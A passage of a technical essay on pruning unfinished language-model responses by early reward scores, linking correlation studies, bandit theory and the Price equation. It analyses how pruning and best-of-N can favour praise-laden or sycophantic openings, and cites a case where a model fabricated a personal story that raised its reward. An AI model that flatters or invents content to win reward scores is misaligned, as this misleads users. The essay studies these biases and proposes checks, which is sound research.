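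The studies of text report correlations instead, but a standard statistical model can turn these into approximate survival rates. Suppose prefix and final rewards follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each has a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear with random scatter. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Among 100 candidates, the best final reward will on average be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is $\rho$, a candidate with that final reward has a prefix reward drawn from

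$$X \sim \mathcal{N}\big(2.51\rho,\; 1-\rho^2\big).$$

The winner needs a prefix reward above 0 to survive a cut to the top half, and above 1.28 to survive a cut to the top tenth. At a correlation of 0.5, its prefix reward averages 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it is almost sure to survive the first cut but has slightly less than an even chance of surviving the second.

| Correlation | Winner survives a cut to the top half | Winner survives a cut to the top tenth |
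|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 49% |
| 0.8 | More than 99% | 89% |
| 0.9 | More than 99% | 99% |

These figures are approximate because they assume fixed cutoffs and hold the winner's final reward at its expected value. Even so, the risk of losing the best candidate depends strongly on the rejection rate. At the correlation that Quamar and colleagues found after 32 tokens, a search could discard half the candidates with little risk, but discarding nine tenths would lose the best one about half the time.

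A larger pool has two opposing effects on whether the winner survives. The best of 5,000 candidates is about 3.68 standard deviations above the mean, further than the best of 100, so it is easier to keep at any given correlation. But a larger pool also fills the memory sooner, so the first cut comes earlier. If that cut came at 2.4% of full length and the square-root model held there, the correlation would be only 0.15, and the winner would survive the first halving about 72% of the time. If responses were a quarter of the maximum length, the same cut would come 9.6% of the way through, raising the correlation to 0.31 and the survival rate to 88%. Several more cuts follow, and each could also eliminate the winner.

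Eliminating the candidate that would have scored highest usually lowers the final reward only slightly. Among 100 candidates, the runner-up scores on average only about 0.36 standard deviations lower, so the final score will be almost as good if the runner-up survives. This is why Speculative Rejection can reach high rewards even if it often misses the best candidate. However, the user may receive a quite different response.

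### A high correlation can hide a bias

If the errors in prefix rewards were pure noise, pruning would lose good candidates at random. It would return a slightly lower-scoring response but wouldn't favor any particular kind. However, some of the errors may be systematic and favor responses with pleasing openings. A correlation coefficient cannot distinguish systematic errors from random ones.

Suppose a fifth of the candidates open with praise, and their prefix and final rewards have the same joint distribution as those of the rest, with a correlation of 0.85. Now suppose praise adds half a standard deviation to the prefix reward and nothing to the final reward. The correlation falls only to 0.83, a change that few experiments would detect. But among the top tenth of candidates by prefix reward at the decision point, the share that open with praise rises from 20% to about 36%. Best-of-N would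 still return a candidate that opens with praise 20% of the time, because praise doesn't affect the final reward.

A bonus for responses with a particular trait barely changes the correlation, because the correlation averages over all the variation in the scores. If a fifth of the candidates get a bonus of half a standard deviation, it explains only about 4% of the variation in prefix rewards. But a strict cut selects from the upper tail, where even a small bonus lifts many candidates above the cutoff. Adding more candidates doesn't solve the problem, since those with the trait get the same bonus. Detecting the bonus requires comparing the errors for responses with and without the trait, which none of the four correlation studies did.

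### Openings also shape what follows

An opening can predict the final reward because it influences the rest of the text. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a smaller model finish responses begun by a stronger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Fewer than ten tokens from the stronger model noticeably raised the average final reward. Additional tokens brought modest gains, and after about 50 tokens the reward began to fall.

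Gemma-2-9B's own responses had an average reward of 0.147, compared with 0.151 for the stronger model's. With at most eight borrowed tokens, Gemma's average rose to 0.150, closing about three quarters of the gap. The same method raised Llama-3-8B's average from 0.144 to 0.146, closing a little over a quarter of its gap. Wang and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, but in a separate check this hardly affected the average reward.

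In one case, the smaller model declined to answer a prompt that asked for a specific event. Given the borrowed opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail and received a higher reward. If the prompt was asking about personal experience, the model made the story up, since a language model has no past of its own. The opening therefore raised the score without clearly improving the response.

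Quamar and colleagues also found evidence that early choices matter. Their search builds a response in four blocks, choosing the best of several candidates for each. With the same total budget, it did better when it tried more candidates for the first block than when it tried more for the last. Averaged over eight language models, the front-loaded schedules beat ordinary sampling in 76.9% of GPT-4.1's judgments on HH-RLHF, against 72.5% for the back-loaded ones. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 64.4% and 57.6%. The judge was a separate model, so the benefit wasn't confined to the reward model's scores.

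### Can a reward model learn from openings alone?

People normally judge whole responses, but the features that decide their preference may already be visible near the start. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting both responses in every training pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and keeping the original preference label. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, on the shortened pairs and evaluated them on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses.

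| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |

Training reward models on only the first half of each response did little harm, and with the RLHFlow data it raised accuracy by six points. The models got clearly worse only when trained on a third or less of each response. Qi and colleagues conclude that preference data contains "shallow preference signals", meaning that most of the difference between a preferred and a rejected response lies in the early tokens.

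The totals combine large changes in opposite directions. With Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow data cut to 50%, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, which accounts for most of the improvement in the total. These gains in reasoning probably arose because the small model had learned something misleading from the later text in the full training data, or because results vary a good deal between training runs. The first half of a solution is unlikely to be better evidence of its correctness than the whole. Chat is the closest category to the responses that a preference-based pruner would score, and there truncation lowered accuracy substantially with Skywork data, slightly with RLHFlow data, and not at all with UltraFeedback data cut to 50%.

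The reward models in this experiment learned from truncated responses, but were tested on RewardBench's complete ones. The table therefore shows that openings can teach a reward model what people like, but not that the model could pick the winner from an opening.

A second experiment trained separate reward models for four qualities in UltraFeedback:

| Quality | Full | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
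|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 82% | 73% |
| Honesty | 87% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 91% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Truthfulness | 85% | 84% | 84% | 83% | 81% | 64% |

Accuracy holds up with as little as about 30% of the text, then drops. At 10%, the models still do better than chance on all four qualities, but accuracy on instruction following is 22 points lower than with the full text. Accuracy on truthfulness falls by 21 points, to the lowest of the four, as one would expect if false claims usually come after the introduction. Accuracy on honesty falls by only 11 points, perhaps because tone and expressions of uncertainty appear earlier. Qi and colleagues don't make clear whether they shortened the test responses here too, so it is uncertain how directly these figures describe judging from an opening.

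They tested something closer to the pruning problem with an "implicit reward", a score computed from how much more probable a response became after a language model was trained on preferences. On truncated Skywork responses, this score agreed with the recorded preferences more often as the text grew longer, but agreement was already high for short openings.

Training a language model directly on truncated preference data gave similar results. The method, DPO, raises the probability of preferred responses without a separate reward model. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% against a reference model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, and training on the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than before training.

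### Is it an artefact of the data?

Language models write from left to right, so a good start may make the rest of a machine-written response better. To check whether this explained the pattern, Qi and colleagues repeated the first experiment with SHP, a dataset of Reddit users' answers ranked by other users' votes. Accuracy on RewardBench was 70.1% after training on full answers, 70.6% with the first half and 67.1% with the first quarter. The drop at one quarter was smaller than for any of the machine-written datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to text from language models. But accuracy on reasoning stayed between 54% and 56% at every length, so even the full answers taught the model little about correctness.

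Length is a more serious concern. Qi and colleagues cut responses by percentage, so a response that was twice as long as the other stayed twice as long. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature examined, with one additional standard deviation of length associated with 5.56 more rating points. A reward model trained on truncated pairs could learn to favor longer responses and apply that preference to full responses. Length can't guide pruning among unfinished candidates, because they all have the same token count at a decision point.

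The pairs may also be easier to rank than the candidates compared in pruning. The responses in UltraFeedback come from language models of different sizes and families, and a weak model's response may be recognizable from clumsy phrasing or a misreading of the question in its first sentence. Pruning ranks candidates from one model, whose openings are likely to be much more alike, so its accuracy for helpfulness at 30% of the text would probably be lower than 87%.

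### Do openings reveal quality, or do judges overrate them?

One explanation for these results, which favours pruning, is that the opening is a fair sample of the whole response. A response that starts well has usually understood the question, chosen a sensible approach and avoided an early mistake, and the transplanted openings suggest that the rest then tends to go well too. Qi and colleagues found something similar when they used a preference-trained model for the first part of each response and an older version for the remainder. This earned a higher reward than blending the two models throughout, when both methods departed equally far from the older model's usual behaviour. The two models also differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first tokens.

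The other explanation is that judges give openings too much weight. Someone comparing two long answers may form an impression in the first few lines and skim the rest. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to overweight openings too. Its prefix rewards would then predict its final rewards very well, because neither depends much on the ending. The correlation would be high even if the model failed to penalize answers that go wrong in the last paragraph.

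The same pattern appears in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, so careless human reading can't fully explain it. But a language model judge may overrate openings too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) shows how to collect direct evidence on human readers, by recording where annotators look while they compare two responses. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator focused on an odd remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", which comes after the response's opening sentence. The annotator evidently read past the opening and still chose that response, but one example doesn't show how common this is.

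A cleaner test would keep the opening fixed and change the ending. If a serious error in the last third barely changes the rating, the judge is relying too much on the opening. The truncation experiments instead removed the ending from both responses, which can't show how much a bad ending should have counted.

Qi and colleagues lean towards the worrying interpretation, even though truncation often improved their results. They warn that alignment based on early tokens is shallow and may raise benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value.

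If raters overrate openings, the reward model's final rewards will reflect that bias, and best-of-N will also favour attractive openings. Early elimination would then add little further bias. It adds more harm when the reward model scores complete responses well but relies on whatever cues the opening contains when scoring a fragment.

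## What does bandit theory guarantee, and which assumptions fail?

Researchers have studied how to stop weak options early since the late 1950s. They have proved that, under certain conditions, elimination almost always keeps the best option. Pruning partial responses by reward resembles this problem, but the early rewards often don't converge on final quality as the proofs require.

### Finding the best arm

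The bandit problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose average payouts differ and are unknown to the player. Each option is an arm, and trying it once is a pull. In best-arm identification, the player uses a fixed budget of pulls and then must name the arm with the highest average payout. Only the final choice counts, so the only harm in pulling a bad arm is that it uses up one pull.

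*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving. The method splits the budget equally over $\log_2 K$ rounds for $K$ arms. In each round it pulls every remaining arm equally often, then drops the half with the lower average rewards.

Suppose a streaming service wants to find the best of eight films and can collect 240 ratings between 0 and 1, enough for three rounds of 80.

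| Film | True average | Round 1 (10 ratings each) | Round 2 (20 each) | Round 3 (40 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.52 | – | – |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | – |
| E | 0.50 | 0.43 | – | – |
| F | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | – |
| G | 0.40 | 0.37 | – | – |
| H | 0.30 | 0.31 | – | – |

Round 1 eliminates film C and keeps the weaker film F by chance. Round 2 corrects the error about F because 20 new ratings give a more accurate average than 10. The error about C is permanent, but it is harmless here because film A has not been eliminated.

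Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, state the guarantee that Karnin and colleagues proved. If $n$ is the total number of pulls, $R$ is the number of rounds, arm 1 is the best and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between its average and that of the $i$-th best arm, then

$$P(\text{wrong arm}) \le 3R\,e^{-n/(8RH_2)}, \qquad H_2=\max_{i\ge 2}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

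$H_2$ measures how hard the problem is, and it grows when many arms are nearly as good as the best. For the eight films it is $3/0.2^2 = 75$, so the bound is $9e^{-n/1800}$. At 240 ratings the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the risk. The true risk is much smaller. In round 3, for example, B would overtake A only about 2% of the time even if every rating were a 0 or a 1. But the bound does show how the risk shrinks as ratings are added. It is 4.3% at 9,600 ratings and 0.02% at 19,200.

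No other method can do much better than elimination in general. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that every strategy has some problem on which its error falls no faster than elimination's, apart from constants. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) shows that the chance of Sequential Halving choosing an arm more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best also falls exponentially with the budget, however close together the top arms are. This guarantee is more relevant to pruning, since a runner-up with almost the same reward is usually good enough.

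All of these results assume that each pull is an independent measurement of an average that doesn't change. Ratings that are too high by chance then tend to cancel out ratings that are too low.

### Arms whose scores change

A reward model normally gives the same prefix the same score every time, so scoring it twice adds no information. To learn more about a candidate, the system has to generate more of it, and the new score is then for a different, longer prefix.

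*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) studies a version of the problem that allows for this. The paper applies it to choosing hyperparameters, the settings for training a machine-learning model, such as how large each training update should be. Each arm is one combination of settings, each pull trains a model with those settings a little longer, and the score is the model's current error on held-out data. The error eventually settles at a limit, and the aim is to find the arm with the lowest limit.

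Their algorithm, Successive Halving, is the same halving procedure, except that it ranks arms by their latest score instead of an average. The analysis needs a new ingredient to replace random noise. In terms of rewards, let $\ell_{i,t}$ be arm $i$'s score after $t$ pulls and $\nu_i$ its limit. The envelope $\gamma_i(t)$ is the smallest function that never increases and satisfies

$$|\ell_{i,t}-\nu_i|\le\gamma_i(t)\quad\text{for all } t.$$

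An arm's envelope at time $t$ is the largest distance from its limit that the arm's score will have at time $t$ or later. Suppose one arm will finish at 8 and another at 6. Once both envelopes are narrower than 1, half the gap, the better arm must stay above 7 and the worse one below 7, so their current order is their final order.

For the whole set of $n$ arms, let $\bar\gamma(t)$ be the widest envelope at time $t$, and let $\bar\gamma^{-1}(a)$ be the first time it is no wider than $a$. Successive Halving is certain to return the best arm if its budget $B$ satisfies

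$$B>2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil\,\max_{i\ge2}\; i\left(1+\bar\gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\nu_1-\nu_i}{2}\right)\right).$$

A cut removes the best arm only if at least half of the remaining arms look better. When many arms remain, some of those that look better must actually be much worse. The condition therefore only requires the early cuts to distinguish the best arm from mediocre ones, not from the runner-up. The close comparisons come later, when few arms remain and each can have more of the budget.

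Suppose eight candidates of 400 tokens each would finish with rewards of 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Best-of-N generates all of them in full, which takes 3,200 tokens. If the envelope starts at 4 points and halves every 50 tokens, the condition requires a budget just above 1,296 tokens, about 40% of what best-of-N uses. If the envelope instead shrinks linearly from 4 points to zero at the last token, the required budget is 4,824 tokens. Pruning might still succeed with far fewer, but the theorem would no longer guarantee success with fewer tokens than best-of-N uses.

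### What changes with text

Candidates correspond to arms, further tokens to pulls, prefix rewards to the changing scores, and final rewards to the limits of those scores. Speculative Rejection with a rejection rate of one half is nearly the same algorithm as Successive Halving. After the first round, each round has half as many candidates as the one before and extends each by twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens per round stays about the same.

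Some of the theory's assumptions hold for text. The prefix reward becomes the final reward at a response's last token, so every reward curve reaches its limit. Jamieson and Talwalkar also require that the curves not depend on the algorithm's choices. Independently sampled candidates meet this condition, because how one candidate would continue doesn't depend on which others the system stops.

The envelope may shrink too late for the guarantee to be useful, because a response that gives its verdict in the last sentence may have a misleading prefix reward until then. If the envelope stays wide until the end for the eight candidates above, the condition requires about 19,200 tokens, six times as many as finishing all of them would take. The widest envelope determines the budget required for the whole set, so one badly misjudged candidate can void the guarantee. With 5,000 candidates, the required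 budget can be lower than the number of tokens needed to finish them all only if the envelope has shrunk to half the gap between the best and median candidates within the first thirteenth of the maximum length.

Nobody knows the envelope of a set of responses in advance. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without it, an algorithm can never rule out that a poor-looking arm is the best, because its curve may be slow to settle. They could derive an envelope for a simple least-squares problem because the training method's convergence rate is known. No comparable result describes how a reward model's score changes as an argument unfolds. The algorithm can run without knowing the envelope, and it does better when the curves settle early, but nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular run was safe from eliminating the best response.

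Unlike ordinary noise, the error from an attractive opening may not shrink as more text is scored. If a film gets a few lucky ratings, more ratings bring its average back down, but if a response opens with praise that raises its reward, the praise stays in the text at every later decision point. If that praise adds 1 point until the substance of the answer appears at token 300, scoring at token 200 instead of token 100 uses twice as much text but leaves the same 1-point error.

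The curves of the two candidates for the mortgage question cross. The praise led at the decision point, but the calculation would usually have finished ahead. Halving handles crossings well if they happen before the cut, but it eliminates a candidate that would have moved ahead only later.

Text generation would fit the original theory if each prefix were an arm and each pull were a complete continuation of it. The final rewards would then be independent draws whose mean is the prefix's value, and Sequential Halving's guarantee would apply once the rewards were rescaled to between 0 and 1. But each pull would take nearly as much compute as finishing a candidate.

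### A bound written for pruning

Cheshmi and colleagues give a guarantee specifically for stopping language-model reasoning early. Let $P_i$ be the score of candidate $i$ after $\tau$ tokens of a reasoning step, and $F_i$ its score at the end of that step. They assume $F_i = g(P_i)+\eta_i$, where $g$ is an increasing function and $\eta_i$ is random noise. The candidate that will end with the highest score is $i^*$. With $N$ candidates, they bound the risk of losing it by

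$$P(i^*\text{ is stopped})\le (N-1)\,e^{-(\Delta/2\sigma)^2},\qquad \Delta=\mathbb{E}[P_{i^*}]-\max_{j\ne i^*}\mathbb{E}[P_j],\quad \Delta>0.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Delta$ is the eventual winner's smallest average lead over any rival at the decision point. With 64 candidates, the bound exceeds 1 when $\Delta = 4\sigma$ and falls to 0.8% when $\Delta = 6\sigma$.

The derivation assumes that expected early scores rank the candidates in the same order as expected final scores, which excludes the bias in question. If praise lifts a weaker response above the eventual winner at the decision point, $\Delta$ is negative and the theorem doesn't apply. The formula would still give a reassuring answer because it squares $\Delta$. A winner that trails by six times the noise gets the same 0.8% as one that leads by six times, although it will almost certainly rank below its rival.

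In best-of-N, all candidates come from the same model and prompt, so they have the same expected prefix reward before generation starts. The lead $\Delta$ is then zero and the bound is $N-1$, which is uninformative. The same is true of branches that share a parent in Cheshmi and colleagues' own search.

Averaging instead over only the cases in which a given candidate turns out best makes its expected lead positive, but the noise then has to include the ordinary spread among candidates. In the normal model used earlier for survival rates, with 64 candidates and a correlation of 0.8, the bound is about 25, while the actual probability that the winner misses the top quarter is about 0.04. The bound is loose partly because the proof bounds the probability that any rival outscores the winner, although the search keeps a quarter of the candidates.

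#### Where prefix length enters

The prefix length $\tau$ does not appear in the bound on the risk, so a longer prefix lowers the bound only if it increases the lead relative to the noise. Cheshmi and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a proof that the risk falls exponentially as the prefix gets longer.

Their simple model of independent token scores, the source of the square-root rule for correlations, can supply the missing link. Suppose the best candidate gains $\delta$ more per token on average than its closest rival, and the score of each token has standard deviation $s$. After $\tau$ tokens the expected lead is $\tau\delta$ and the noise is $s\sqrt{\tau}$. Substituting these into the bound gives

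$$(N-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau\,\delta^2}{4s^2}\right),$$

which does fall exponentially with prefix length. How fast depends on the advantage per token. With 64 candidates and $\delta=0.5s$, about 115 tokens bring the bound down to 5%. With $\delta=0.1s$, it takes almost 2,900.

This version assumes that a better response is better at the same rate from its first token to its last, so it excludes better responses that start out behind. If the rival's opening adds a one-off bonus of $5s$ and $\delta=0.1s$, the rival leads on average for the first 50 tokens. At token 25, less noise would make the search more likely to rank the wrong candidate first. The better response eventually overtakes the rival here only because each later token counts equally toward the score, and preference training doesn't make real reward models behave that way.

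The experiments don't show a steady benefit from longer prefixes either. On SAT-MATH, a set of mathematics questions from a US college-entrance test, Cheshmi and colleagues ran searches with 64 candidates and a small process reward model called Skywork. Their results were:

| Language model | No early rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 44.1% | 44.6% | 39.5% |
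| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 51.3% | 53.9% | 55.1% |

Waiting longer helped Qwen and hurt Llama. These figures measure answer accuracy, while the bound concerns whether the highest scorer survives, so they don't directly contradict it. But they suggest that something other than random scoring error matters, such as how each model writes. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes independent noise and a fixed prefix length. They also warn that early rejection could reinforce hidden biases when scores don't track final quality.

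### Do early rankings hold in practice?

A method can work well without a useful guarantee, and hyperparameter search is the best-studied example. Jamieson and Talwalkar compared 100 settings for one type of classifier, and Successive Halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than training all of them equally. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024), Egele, Mohr and colleagues made a far more extreme cut. They sampled 200 settings for a neural network, trained each for one epoch (a single pass through the training data), kept the best three and trained those fully. Final performance was often only slightly worse, and more elaborate rules for when to stop a network added little or nothing.

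That is encouraging for pruning, since it shows that early rankings can be reliable even without a proof. Egele and colleagues had expected slow starters to be a bigger problem. Researchers call the tendency to discard slow starters "short-horizon bias". It arises because halving relies on the implicit assumption that the curves it cuts off would not have crossed the others later.

Successive Halving does less well when curves do cross. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how the error of 24 standard learning algorithms changes as the training set grows, using 72 datasets. About 14% of the resulting curves did not show the usual steady improvement with diminishing returns. The researchers then ran Successive Halving on two groups of five algorithms. It almost always chose the best or second-best algorithm in the group whose curves rarely crossed. In the group whose curves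 often crossed, it did so less often and ended with larger errors.

The irregular curves were concentrated in certain algorithms, making up 1.5% of the curves for decision trees, 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. Some of the neural networks barely improved at first and then suddenly got much better. Early cuts would tend to discard such algorithms systematically. Pruning could likewise discard responses that build up slowly to an answer.

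Hyperband deals with the uncertainty by running several halving schedules. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, start from the observation that a fixed budget can buy a short look at many options or a long look at a few. The right balance depends on how soon the curves separate, which nobody knows beforehand. Hyperband therefore gives each of several schedules, called brackets, roughly the same budget. In an example with a maximum of 81 epochs, the brackets are:

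| Settings at the start | Epochs before the first cut | Settings trained for all 81 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | No cut | 5 |

When these brackets were used to tune an image-recognition network, the one in the second row did best, and Hyperband as a whole came close to it. On two harder image datasets, the most aggressive schedule tested beat every other method by a wide margin. The bracket without cuts protects against misleading early scores. Applied to text, it would finish a few candidates regardless of how they open, but five finished candidates are unlikely to include a response as good as the best of thousands.

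How far any of this carries over to chat responses is uncertain. A half-trained classifier can already be tested on its final task by measuring its error on held-out data, but half a response may not contain the answer yet. The hyperparameter studies also measure only how good the chosen setting is, so they would not show whether early cuts always favour one of two settings that finish equally well. For responses, that kind of bias could mean a consistent preference for one style over another.

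### Theory for slow starters

*Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023) analyses arms that improve each time the player pulls them. The goal is to find the arm that would be best if it received the whole budget of $T$ pulls. One of the paper's two algorithms judges each arm by its recent scores. The other adds the gain the arm would make if it kept improving at its recent rate. The second algorithm therefore gives credit to an arm that is behind but catching up, which ranking by prefix reward never does.

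In a simulated example with five arms, one arm was best at the end of budgets up to 185 pulls, and another was best at the end of longer budgets. With budgets below 185 pulls, every algorithm chose wrongly more than 20% of the time. Just above 185 pulls, the extrapolating algorithm began to choose correctly with some consistency, while the one that used recent scores needed more than 1,000 pulls to bring its error rate below 5%.

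Mussi and colleagues also proved that some problems can't be solved on a small budget by any method. Suppose the gain from the $n$-th pull shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$, so a lower $\beta$ means that arms keep improving for longer. With enough arms, there are cases where no algorithm beats a random guess unless

$$T\ge\sum_{i\ne i^*}\left(\frac{1}{8\Delta_i}\right)^{1/(\beta-1)}.$$

With gaps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 12.5 pulls per inferior arm when $\beta=2$ and 156 when $\beta=1.5$. Intuitively, a player must follow each inferior arm until it clearly can't catch up.

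Even this theory assumes that scores never fall and that each gain is no larger than the one before. Prefix rewards can violate both assumptions. A false claim can lower the score, and a conclusion that answers the question can raise it more than all the preceding sentences did. Extrapolating from recent progress would miss that jump, because the score may be flat just before it.

### Theory for misleading signals

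Other work treats the early score as a proxy for one that takes more compute to obtain. In *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023), the player knows the largest error each proxy measurement can have, and drops an arm only if it would still fall short with that error added to its score. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024) also assumes a known maximum bias. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) extends the approach to proxies that get more accurate with use, but still rules out an arm only when it trails on the proxy by at least twice the remaining error.

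This is a much stricter test than the one pruning applies. In Sun and colleagues' bank-account example, the refusal's score rose from 2.92 to 8.19, so the maximum error had to be at least 5.27 points. With an error that large in either direction, the refusal could have ended as low as −2.35 and the other response as high as 3.39, so a cautious player would have had to keep both, even in this easy case. Part of the error is a rise that unfinished responses share, and correcting for it would narrow the ranges. The remaining error differs between responses and would include the effect of a front-loaded trait.

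A proxy can also help without a known limit on its error if the player keeps collecting real rewards. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) uses the proxy to predict part of the random variation in the real rewards and subtracts it, so it needs fewer real measurements. The method still works if the proxy is wrong on average. But it is suited to arms that the player can measure repeatedly, and a candidate response has only one final reward. Once the system has observed that reward, it no longer needs the proxy for that candidate.

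Most of the recent applications of bandit and stopping theory to language models work only with complete responses. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats each query as an arm and shifts computation towards the queries where it will produce the most correct answers. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) and *BEACON* (2025) address when to stop sampling, and *BARS* (2026) addresses how to identify the majority answer on a limited budget. These papers' guarantees don't apply to a method that judges responses by their openings.

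The condition that fits the worry about pleasing openings best comes from research on recommendations, where the outcome of interest may take months to appear. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) discusses replacing it with a prediction from earlier signals. This is sound only if, among other things, the early prediction captures everything about the chosen action that matters for the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogacy assumption. For pruning, it would mean that two candidates with the same prefix reward have the same expected final reward, whatever their openings look like:

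$$\mathbb{E}[\text{final reward}\mid\text{prefix reward},\ \text{trait}]=\mathbb{E}[\text{final reward}\mid\text{prefix reward}].$$

A front-loaded trait breaks this equality. In the earlier example, praise adds half a standard deviation to the prefix reward and nothing to the final reward, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.85 among otherwise similar responses. If a response with praise and one without it have the same prefix reward, the final reward of the one with praise will be about 0.43 standard deviations lower on average. Unlike an envelope, the equality can be checked with ordinary data, by finishing a sample of candidates, matching them by prefix reward, and comparing the final rewards of those with and without the trait.

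## How does pruning change the mix of surviving responses?

Pruning makes a trait more common when candidates with the trait survive more often than those without it. An exact formula gives the size of the change. With different weights, the same formula describes best-of-N and reinforcement learning, so it offers a way to work out which traits pruning would spread and best-of-N would not.

### A formula for the change

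Let $g$ be 1 for a candidate with the trait and 0 for one without it. Let $S$ be 1 for a survivor and 0 for a candidate that the system stops. The product $gS$ is 1 only for survivors with the trait, so their share among all survivors is $\mathbb{E}[gS]/P(S=1)$. Subtracting the original share, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid S=1]-\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[gS]-\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[S]}{P(S=1)}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

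The covariance is positive when candidates with the trait survive more often than those without it, and zero when the trait and survival are unrelated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates open with praise, and 250 candidates survive, of which 110 open with praise. The covariance is 0.110 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.035. Dividing by the survival rate of 0.25 gives 0.14, so the share that open with praise rises by 14 percentage points, from 30% to 44%.

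This is arithmetic, so it holds for any pool and any cut, whether or not the trait caused candidates to survive. If the candidates that open with praise happen to explain things more clearly, pruning with a reward model that scores only clarity will still make praise more common.

Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the usual version:

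$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here $w$ is an individual's fitness and $z$ its trait. If fitness is just survival, the average fitness $\bar w$ is the survival rate, and dividing by it gives the formula for pruning plus one extra term. The extra term accounts for changes in the trait between one generation and the next. It is zero for opening praise, which stays in the text, but it may not be zero for agreement, because a response can agree with the user for a hundred tokens and then correct the user. The share of survivors that agree at the decision point can therefore differ from the share that agree once finished.

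When a trait is either present or absent, the formula can also be written in terms of survival rates. If $p$ is the trait's original share, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the survival rates with and without it, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)}{P(S=1)}.$$

In the example, 36.7% of the candidates that open with praise survive, compared with 20% of the others, which again gives an increase of 14 percentage points. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the candidates have the trait and zero when none do, so pruning can't spread a trait that the language model never produces. A rare trait gains little in absolute terms. If 1% of candidates opened with praise and praise helped them just as much, a cut to the top quarter would raise the share to about 1.7%.

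### Best-of-N as a very strict cut

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the corresponding result for best-of-N. Let $U(y)$ be the reward quantile of response $y$, meaning the fraction of the language model's responses to the prompt that score no higher than $y$. Then the trait's share changes by

$$N\operatorname{Cov}\!\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big).$$

This follows from the survival formula. A response wins if all $N-1$ rivals score below it, which has probability $U^{N-1}$. One candidate in $N$ wins, so the survival rate is $1/N$, and dividing $U^{N-1}$ by this rate gives $NU^{N-1}$. The proof assumes that candidates never tie for first place.

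The power $N-1$ makes best-of-N extremely selective. With 120 candidates, a response at the 99th percentile is about 36 times as likely to reach the user as it would be under ordinary sampling, while one at the 95th percentile is about a quarter as likely. The effect on a trait therefore depends on how common it is among the very best scorers, which can't always be inferred from its average reward. Suppose the average score is 0.3 points lower for responses with a trait than for those without it, but the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1. Responses with the trait are still almost three times as likely to score at least 2 points above the other group's average. Best-of-N with a large pool would then select for the trait despite its negative reward tilt.

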